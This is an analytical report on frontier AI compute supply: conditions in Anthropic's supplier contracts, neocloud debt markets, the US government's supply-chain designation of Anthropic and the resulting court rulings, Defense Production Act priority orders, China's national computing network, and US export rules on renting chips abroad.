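The conditions include the supplier's ability to get financing, facilities or regulatory approval. In the amended filing, Anthropic named several suppliers:

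| Supplier | Commitment | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | reportedly $45 billion | Nscale must use "best efforts" to obtain financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of the contract | Lambda must secure the lease on its facility |
| AMD | up to 2 gigawatts of chips | The deal must satisfy terms on pricing, financing, purchases and capacity |

Nscale must try hard under a duty to use best efforts, but if every lender refuses, it hasn't necessarily broken the contract. Anthropic would then probably owe nothing and have no chips. Lambda's condition means that if Nvidia does hold the lease on the Texas building, almost the whole Lambda contract depends on Nvidia's willingness to pass the building on.

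AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, agreed in July to supply Anthropic from the first half of 2027 and to invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). The deal's conditions leave the price and financing partly open, although the announcement sounded like a firm order.

Anthropic warned investors that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers' financing becomes scarcer or more costly. Anthropic itself owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity.

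Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and only $4.3 billion of that was conditional or terminable. The other $209.5 billion in conditional or terminable payments falls due later. A credit squeeze among neoclouds would therefore hardly affect Anthropic's compute in early 2027, but it could prevent much of the growth planned for 2028 and later.

Anthropic could lose SpaceX's chips months before Nscale's arrive. If SpaceX gives notice as early as the contracts allow, it can take back its chips by the end of May 2027 at the latest, while Nscale's first chips are due at the end of that year. Cape Fear Advisors compare the SpaceX lease to a bridge that either side can cut before the far bank is built. The lease also seems to fall mostly outside the $213.8 billion, because its full fee of $3.1 billion a month would exceed $4.3 billion within six weeks.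 If so, more than 24% of Anthropic's commitments depend on decisions not yet made.

### Lenders in the autumn of 2026

Elon Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds. SpaceX competes with them to rent out chips and had just raised $40 billion in debt, so Musk gains if customers and lenders believe him. Some of the stronger evidence also supports his claims.

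The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record in October, according to *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The price implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, or roughly 17% a year. Such figures usually overstate the real odds, because sellers of the insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect. Still, CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, against $5.5 billion in cash, and borrowed another $4.2 billion in September. In November, one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business", and the company ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being.

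Nebius, another neocloud, took a 364-day loan from Citi, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Neoclouds were taking short-term loans and borrowing against their hardware, while the market for riskier long-term bonds was on hold until after the US midterm elections. A neocloud that funds a six-year contract with a one-year loan has to find a new lender long before the lab has paid enough rent to clear the debt. If interest rates have risen by then, the contract may no longer be profitable.

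The research firm Gartner predicted in October that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030. It estimated that data center owners need $8.6 trillion in revenue to cover their investment and financing, and forecast only $3.6 trillion from the AI products that use those data centers. Gartner was forecasting demand, not reporting what lenders are doing. The 80% is also a share of companies rather than chips, and many small neoclouds could close without much effect on the total number of chips.

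A CoreWeave spokesperson told Fortune that lenders do distinguish speculative capacity from companies with creditworthy customers, signed revenue and a record of delivery. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but large deals did continue. Cape Fear Advisors recorded a $63 billion financing vehicle for Anthropic in the same week as Musk's post, and SpaceX's $51.3 billion chip lease with an Apollo affiliate followed on December 1.

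Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, said in October that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure, partly because governments were borrowing so much. Apollo profits when borrowers have few other sources of funding, but his claim is consistent with the deals. When capital is short, lenders choose the safest borrowers first, and hyperscalers were raising money at the same time.

Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. In the autumn, lenders seem to have withdrawn from neoclouds that offer only their own credit. This does not refute Epoch's argument, because its main examples were backed by Broadcom or Google. Lenders were still willing to finance chips for a leading lab if a stronger company guaranteed the debt or the borrower had other income. Under those conditions, neocloud contracts are much less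 useful to a smaller lab than to the few labs whose suppliers will guarantee the debt.

### Who gets the chips if a neocloud fails

If a neocloud stops repaying its loans, another operator will most likely take over and the lab will keep paying rent, perhaps after an interruption. The lenders can claim the chips they accepted as collateral, while the building usually belongs to a landlord. The lenders and the landlord would both lose money if the chips stood idle or went into storage.

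Whether the lab can keep its old price depends mostly on market rents. In a US bankruptcy, a company can reject contracts that lose it money, and the customer must then claim damages alongside other unsecured creditors. Lenders will want to keep the lab if rents have fallen below the contract price, but if compute has become scarce and rents have risen, whoever takes over has a reason to reject the contract and ask for more. So the lab would be most likely to lose its chips when it most needed them, although a neocloud is also less likely to fail when rents are high.

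Feeley (2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*) expects most of the lasting value to be in sites with power and grid connections, because chips lose value faster than neoclouds repay the loans against them. Feeley cites data showing that H100 rents fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Rents have since recovered strongly, even for older chips, as Oracle's contract renewals showed. Lenders holding older chips as collateral are therefore safer than Feeley suggests, at least while the shortage lasts.

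Feeley also expects companies with strong credit and their own power supply to buy the failed neoclouds' assets at a discount. The buyers would mostly be hyperscalers, and perhaps SpaceX. These companies also develop AI models or hold large stakes in labs. The chips could keep serving the same lab for years. When that lab's contract ended, the new owner, rather than a neocloud with no AI project of its own, would decide who got the chips next, and it might keep them for itself.

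The contracts behind Anthropic's own buildout already allow such a transfer. If Fluidstack failed to pay its rent at Lake Mariner, Google could pay it and take over the lease. Anthropic would then depend on Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, for the building.

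## The US government's power over private compute contracts

No public filing suggests that a government ordered any of the compute contracts described so far. In February 2026, however, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from much of American business. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that no company working with the military could do any business with the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military, so to comply they would have had to give up either that work or their business with Anthropic, which now owes them at least $276 billion.

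### What the government ordered

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

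On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused, and the government took four measures.

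| Measure | What it required | Effect on companies that rent chips to Anthropic | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, February 27 | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | None | California court ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Military contractors, suppliers and partners must end "any commercial activity with Anthropic" | They would have to stop or lose military work | California court ruled against it in August |
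| Designation under a 2010 defense procurement law | No Anthropic products in the military's national security systems | They could not supply Claude for those systems | California court ruled against it in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | No Anthropic products in department contracts or subcontracts | They could not supply Claude for department work | Appeals court upheld it in September |

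On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems. He also told them to write the ban into contracts with military suppliers.

### Could the ban have reached Amazon's chips?

Both formal designations concern what Anthropic supplies to the government. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic is the buyer, and nothing it makes enters a military system. The cloud companies would have had to leave Claude out of their work for the department, but they could have kept renting chips to Anthropic. Anthropic read the department's letter the same way, arguing that the designation "doesn't (and can't)" limit business relationships unrelated to a contractor's military work.

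Hegseth's post had no such limit. Renting out chips is commercial activity, so the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would also have covered SpaceX, which launches military satellites, and Nvidia to the extent that it supplies the military.

Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, reached the same conclusion. The government's lawyers eventually conceded the point and asked the California court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. The court refused, noting that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by "quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with companies that ignored it.

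A cloud company that lost military work in this way might never receive an order it could challenge. The pressure would depend on how much that work was worth. The department's main shared cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won in 2022, is capped at $9 billion in total. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon alone average $11.0 billion a year. Amazon has other military and intelligence customers, and a hostile administration could also hurt it outside procurement. Still, on revenue alone, Amazon would now have a strong reason to keep Anthropic. It had less reason in February, before the two companies signed the big contract.

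### Two courts, two answers

The government's case relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations and might disable or alter Claude during one. He added that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in an active operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The department and cloud companies test each new version before use. Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to the operation in question, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

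On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and the court held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. It also cited an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

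On September 25, the appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the 2018 designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges found that the department had ample support for its decision. Limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

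The courts may have disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. But that difference doesn't explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's motive.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in August that the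 government was likely to appeal in the California case.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but it has no legal basis for telling Amazon to stop renting chips to Anthropic.

### The effect on Anthropic's contracts

Within days of the measures, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place. Losses on that scale could have indirectly affected its compute, since Google can defer some of its funding for Anthropic if the company misses revenue targets.

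Hegseth's post had no visible effect on the compute contracts. Anthropic reached agreements with Google on shares and with Broadcom on deferred rent in March 2026, the month after the post. The big Amazon deal followed in April and the SpaceX lease in May. SpaceX's decision is the most striking because the government is one of its main customers.

However, these deals are weak evidence that suppliers would defy a ban. The California court suspended Hegseth's order on March 26, after 27 days, so Amazon and SpaceX announced their deals while the order was not in effect. The court attributed the calm since March to that suspension.

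### A priority order for cloud capacity

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth also threatened to use, is a better tool for moving compute. Congress passed the law in 1950, during the Korean War. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, describes it as contemplating "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". Title I lets the president require companies to fill national defense orders before all others.

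The military uses this power routinely for parts and materials. Suppose it wanted 100,000 chips for six months from a cloud company that had already rented out its whole fleet, partly to Anthropic. Under the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The Defense Department decides that the order serves an approved defense program. Commerce oversees priorities for most industrial goods and services, and it lets the Defense Department place orders itself.
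2. The Defense Department sends the cloud company a signed order with a delivery date and a rating. An order rated DX outranks one rated DO, and both outrank every ordinary commercial contract.
3. The company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and ten to answer a DX order. Prior commitments to ordinary customers are not a valid reason to refuse. If it still can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
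4. The company uses any idle capacity first, then takes chips from ordinary customers. The rules don't tell it which customers to displace.
5. If it needs more equipment to fill the order, it passes the rating on to its own suppliers, such as Nvidia, which must then serve it first.

The government pays for the capacity, and the company can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. A company that willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison.

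The fourth step gives the supplier considerable power. Google, for example, could decide whether to take the chips from Anthropic or from a smaller customer. Its own researchers at DeepMind might not lose any, because they use Google's chips without placing an order.

A company may also refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A lab that used all its chips itself might be able to reject a priority order, while SpaceX, which has rented out hundreds of thousands of chips, would have much weaker grounds for refusing.

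### What the displaced customer could do

Anthropic probably couldn't recover its losses from the cloud company. Under Section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976, an appeals court applied this protection in Eastern Air Lines' lawsuit against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets delivered late because of the Vietnam War. It held that the protection could cover informal government requests for priority as well as formal orders.

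Suing the government would probably fail too. During the First World War, the government took a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer named Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Anthropic's rights to cloud capacity look much like Omnia's rights to steel.

Anthropic would presumably not have to pay for chips it couldn't use, but private contract terms determine whether the lost months would reduce its overall minimum commitment. Section 707 would also not excuse a supplier that used a small government order as a pretext to take back far more chips than the order required.

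### What remains untested

No court appears to have ruled on a Defense Production Act priority order for AI computing capacity. The Act covers "services" and "facilities", which Congress defined broadly, so cloud rental probably qualifies. The government has used the Act on AI companies, but only to get information. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

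It is less clear how far the government could go in helping a private lab. If the Defense Department hired OpenAI to develop a military model under a rated contract, OpenAI could pass the rating on to its cloud suppliers, but only for the capacity the contract required. Anthropic might then lose chips to OpenAI. Rating all of a lab's research as national defense would stretch the law much further. Presidents Clinton and Bush set some precedent for helping a private company in January 2001, when they used the Act to make gas suppliers keep serving a struggling California utility.

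A priority order also can't fully substitute for a merger. The government can use one to move chips to a project, but not to assign a rival lab's researchers to it, because the Act excludes employment contracts.

The Act's priority powers lapse unless Congress renews them. A 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025, and the administration was still making new use of the Act a year later. On October 8, 2026, it announced plans to spend up to $150 million on refineries (US Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Later that month, the president formally found that shortfalls in energy production threatened national defense (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

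The refinery money comes under Title III, which covers funding. The expiry date in the 2018 renewal applied to both Title III and the priority power, so new Title III spending suggests, but doesn't prove, that the priority power is also in force. Section 707 is permanent, so a supplier that obeyed an order would have some protection even if the priority power had lapsed.

### Powers that choose between companies

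Most federal policy on compute affects how many chips and data centers the country has, and leaves companies to compete for them. It affects the largest project's share mainly by changing the country's total, while a priority order can change how much compute one project gets.

| Government power | Main effect | Does it choose between companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Shuts a supplier out of government work | Yes, it targets a named company |
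| Priority order | Moves capacity to a defense contract | Yes, though the supplier may choose who loses chips |
| Title III funding | Pays for more production | Yes, officials choose the recipients |
| Federal land | Provides sites for data centers | Yes, once an agency selects a developer |
| Permits | Change how fast companies can build | Mostly no |
| Export controls | Limit which foreign buyers can get chips | Rarely between American labs |

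Export controls have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Chips that Nvidia can't sell there can go to buyers elsewhere, including American cloud companies, but the controls don't determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets to use them. Officials do choose between companies when they grant a license to one exporter or foreign buyer and refuse another.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Every developer can benefit in principle, but those that already have sites and money benefit most. The order could bring forward some of the conditional capacity in Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts, but the labs and their suppliers would still decide who used it.

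In July 2025, the Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Offering federal land is background policy that could add to the supply of compute, but the department makes a direct choice when it picks a developer. Developers often have a tenant lined up, so that choice also influences which lab gets the capacity.

The most open favoritism so far has involved Title III money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration had directed funds to projects with Republican support, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries under the Act. An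 administration could similarly help one lab by funding its supplier's power plant or data center, without displacing any other customer. This would add capacity only once construction was finished, whereas a priority order and China's attempts to pool idle computing power both draw on existing capacity.

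## China's attempts to pool idle computing power

Chinese officials have tried to bring spare compute to whoever needs it, while the US government leaves companies to find their own, though it could use a priority order to take some of their compute. A building boom left many Chinese data centers underused, and Beijing is linking them into a national network that rents out their capacity. Yet China's leading AI companies were short of compute in 2026, and some rented Nvidia chips abroad.

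### Why data centers stood idle

Local governments backed much of the surplus capacity. Under a national project called "East Data, West Computing", data centers in western regions with plentiful wind and hydropower process data for the crowded eastern coast. Beijing also encouraged local officials to fast-track construction. By the end of 2024, developers had announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150, according to TechRadar.

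Demand for rented chips fell, though investors had expected it to keep growing. Sixth Tone describes the idle centers as optimized for the kind of AI work done before DeepSeek. In 2025, DeepSeek's strong free models gave smaller companies less reason to train their own. Serving users requires quick answers, which favors sites near large cities. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) reported that the chips were also a problem. A center with older chips, or a few hundred each of several makes, can't offer a lab one large block of identical chips.

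Estimates of the idle share vary widely. Chinese press reports said up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, while TechRadar reported in July 2025 that many data centers ran at 20% to 30% of capacity. Such rates depend on whether a chip counts as used whenever it is rented or only while it is calculating. China's State Information Centre gave a utilization rate of under 5%, but that figure covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it is a poor guide to AI chips.

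By 2026 many Chinese companies were short of computing power. In March, daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, passed 140 trillion, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier, according to *织就算力一张网* (2026). Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company didn't have enough compute. Tencent had planned to invest more than the 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion) it invested in 2025, but it couldn't buy enough AI chips.

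The rating agency Dagong Credit found temporary shortages and long-term idleness at the same time. Tencent could have rented the idle centers if they had offered what it needed, so much of the surplus was probably the wrong kind of compute or in the wrong place.

### How the national network is meant to work

According to *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a report by the state research institute CAICT, users can't find scattered compute, move work to it or use it well. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, to address these problems. The plan covers "public" compute, which seems to mean capacity on offer to outside users. The ministry aimed to set common standards and connect the public compute of the country's leading providers by the end of 2026, and to connect nearly all public compute by 2028.

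The network combines several steps:

1. A data center registers its capacity under a standard identifier. Regional and industry platforms collect the identifiers and pass them to a national platform.
2. Telecom companies connect the sites with fast lines. By June 2026 China had more than 70 such corridors between computing hubs and key regions, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).
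3. Providers offer their capacity for sale in an online marketplace, which lists more than 2,000 computing products.
4. Scheduling software sends a customer's job and data to a suitable center, which returns the result. It can also shift work from busy hours to quiet ones.
5. Some local governments issue vouchers that cover part of a user's bill.

The vouchers are small by the standards of a frontier lab. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and a major data center hub, sets aside 50 million yuan (about $7 million) a year for them, according to Lian (2026). At the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for an H200, this budget would rent about 160 chips for a year.

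The plan describes the network as led by the market and promoted by the government. Officials help buyers and sellers find each other, but the plan doesn't oblige providers to give their chips to a chosen AI project. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Monitoring could make it easier for the government to requisition chips later, but it doesn't give any lab the right to use them.

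### Who uses it so far

The national marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers by September 2026. According to Huanqiu, a separate, older network for supercomputing centers supplied about 10 billion core-hours in 2024, the equivalent of about 1.1 million processor cores running all year. Core-hours mainly measure scientific computing, so this total is weak evidence about AI computing.

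The network's operators credit it with large gains. An engineer who helps lead it said that utilization at connected centers rose by an average of 40% in 2024. An executive at Sugon, the computer maker involved in the network's main site in Zhengzhou, said that utilization had since risen from under 50% to 100%. Both have an interest in the network's success, and the surge in demand for AI would have put some of the idle chips to use anyway.

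The users that state media describe are mostly small companies and researchers. In a report by Huanqiu, a Beijing weather company rents compute for its forecasts, and a Zhengzhou laboratory uses both physical simulation and AI to design antibodies. Automation on the network could cut a month of such work to a week. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes a satellite station in the mountains of Hubei that gets its compute from the center next door, so it has little need for a national network.

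Xinhua also lists training large AI models as a possible use of the network. But if Moonshot or DeepSeek trained its main models there, state media would have strong reason to publicize it.

### Why small jobs travel better than large ones

A signal takes up to about 20 milliseconds to travel between China's eight main computing hubs. That is fast enough for a weather company, which sends its data once and gets a forecast back. But SpaceX had trouble at Colossus 1 over a distance of about 10 miles, where the delay is about 1/250 as long.

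The amount of data the sites must exchange is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose two sites train one model with a trillion weights and exchange two bytes per weight after every step. That is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second line. If the calculations in each step take 10 seconds, the chips spend four-fifths of their time waiting. Engineers can compress the data or have the sites exchange it less often, but the model may then learn less from each step.

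Different chips add to the problem, as they did inside Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that the network has to combine Nvidia's CUDA software with CANN, Huawei's equivalent. A scheduler can avoid the problem for small jobs by sending each to a center with the right chips. A single training run across all the centers would need software that works on every type of chip at once, and a power cut or network failure at one site could hold up the rest.

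Supercomputing users already work at about three centers at once on average, so spreading separate jobs across centers is practical. Fang Lei of the cloud provider Jiuzhang told China Securities Journal that a model developer could buy compute from several companies and use it together over fast network lines. Fang thinks customers should build the software for this themselves, because they care most about the cost. Anthropic has built such software to work across its clouds without a national network.

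### How the leading labs get their compute

ByteDance and Alibaba both train their own models and run large cloud businesses. Like Google, they can give their researchers chips without a rental contract. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, and DeepSeek have no comparable cloud, so they have to buy or rent chips. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Alibaba said in 2024 that it had invested about $800 million in Moonshot. That investment gives it a reason to supply the smaller lab with computing power, much as Amazon's investment in Anthropic does for Amazon.

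US export controls make it hard for any of these companies to buy the best chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The rule caps shipments of each product to China at half of what its maker ships to US customers.

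Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, explains that a Chinese company needed a license to receive advanced chips even at its own data center in Malaysia. But it could legally rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that owned them.

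Leading Chinese companies took advantage of this. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for them, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. By August 2026, a US agency was mapping such rentals after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the loophole (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). That suggests Moonshot used chips outside China, but doesn't show how many.

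In November companies hurried to reserve more foreign capacity before the rules changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) cites three unnamed Reuters sources, who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so and that smaller labs were considering Southeast Asia.

### The US rule of November 2026

The new US rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

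The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. This is just over a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek V3, which used H800s, chips that calculate as fast as H100s.

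| Route to Nvidia chips | Who owns the chips | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips for use in China | Chinese company | License required, with case-by-case review for some chips |
| Building a data center in a third country | Chinese company | License required |
| Renting more than about 760 H100s in a third country | Foreign operator | License required, by February 17, 2027 for existing services |
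| Renting fewer | Foreign operator | Below the remote-access threshold |

Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has a US parent company. That makes it harder to build new capacity there, even for small rentals.

BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one large cluster over several linked buildings. Separate small sites might stay below it and could still run finished models for users. That would fit a SemiAnalysis forecast, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese labs may move training back to China and keep inference overseas.

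An operator that keeps serving Chinese customers above the threshold without a license may "face future export restrictions". The threat is strongest for companies that want to buy more Nvidia chips, and it seems to have worked quickly. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. It also notes that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

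### Commercial supply and the national total

Chinese labs appear to do far more of their most important work on their own chips and commercial rentals than on the state network. If foreign rentals shrink, more training will have to happen in China, but the labs will need large new clusters more than spare capacity at scattered older sites. Some local governments are encouraging companies to build such clusters. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) supports clusters of at least 10,000 chips in Xinjiang, more than 1,000 miles away. Chongqing wants 100 EFLOPS of AI compute that it can assign to users by 2027. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese AI statistics usually do, one EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100s, and the whole target would be well under half of Colossus 1's computing power.

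China's official total was 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. By the same conversion, that is about 2.2 million H100s, only 30% or so more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The true total may be much higher, because official figures may leave out some of the chips smuggled into China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to electricity, that would be almost 1.9 million H100-equivalents, though it would be nearer 1 million if most of the chips are H100s. Their public evidence is indirect and relies partly on trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there, but those imports include ordinary servers.

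Compute that Chinese labs rent abroad makes the largest project's share even harder to calculate. Suppose China's biggest project uses 100,000 H100-equivalents at home and 200,000 in Malaysia, and the official total is right. The project's share is 4.5% if only chips in China count, and 12.5% if the Malaysian chips are added to both the project's compute and China's total. Malaysia could also count those chips as its own, and the lab might lose them within months if BIS refused the operator a license.

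## Whether the contracts favor one project or several

China's national network mostly serves small companies and researchers. In the United States, two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have rented most of the largest blocks of compute. At the end of 2025, the largest American project could use roughly 15% to 20% of the AI compute running in the country. The five leading labs together could use about three and a half times as much as that project.

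### Where the compute went

| Supplier | User | Capacity running | Capacity promised | Does the supplier build competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | More than 1 million Trainium2 chips in April 2026, about 0.9 GW | Up to 5 GW more | Yes |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Some Nvidia chips since November 2025, number undisclosed | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, plus 2 GW of Trainium | Yes |
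| Google | Anthropic | Undisclosed | About 3.5 GW of TPUs, starting in 2027 | Yes |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Undisclosed | $250 billion of services | Yes |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Undisclosed | At least $44.9 billion of services | Yes |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | About 325,000 chips under the June terms, probably more since | The rest of the October order, due in December 2026 | Yes |
| SpaceX | Google | Undisclosed | About 110,000 chips from October 2026 | Yes |
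| Oracle | OpenAI | Nearly all of Abilene's 0.82 GW | 4.5 GW across several sites | No |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Up to $22.4 billion of services | No |
| Fluidstack | Anthropic | Undisclosed | 1.43 GW at five sites | No |
| Nscale | Anthropic | None | About 0.46 GW, starting in late 2027 | No |

A "yes" in the last column can mean different things for different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the labs inside Google and Meta as much more advanced than those inside Microsoft and Amazon, so Google has more to lose from a strong competitor than Amazon does.

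Every supplier in the table that builds its own models also rents to a rival, and Amazon and Microsoft each rent to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller labs get some capacity too, and SpaceX rents to the startup Reflection AI under a contract worth $150 million a month, according to Epoch AI. Meta owns more chips than OpenAI rents, yet in 2025 it signed deals to rent computing power from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius that may total $7 billion to $8 billion a year.

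### The largest project's share at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind may have had more. The median estimate for it is 1.58 million, but the range extends to 2.55 million because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. The calculation below treats OpenAI as the largest project.

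Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but some were still in transit or not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

| Step | Six months to install | Three months to install |
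|---|---|---|
| World compute running | 12 million | 16 million |
| US compute running (72%) | 8.6 million | 11.5 million |
| OpenAI's share (1.74 million ÷ US compute) | 20% | 15% |

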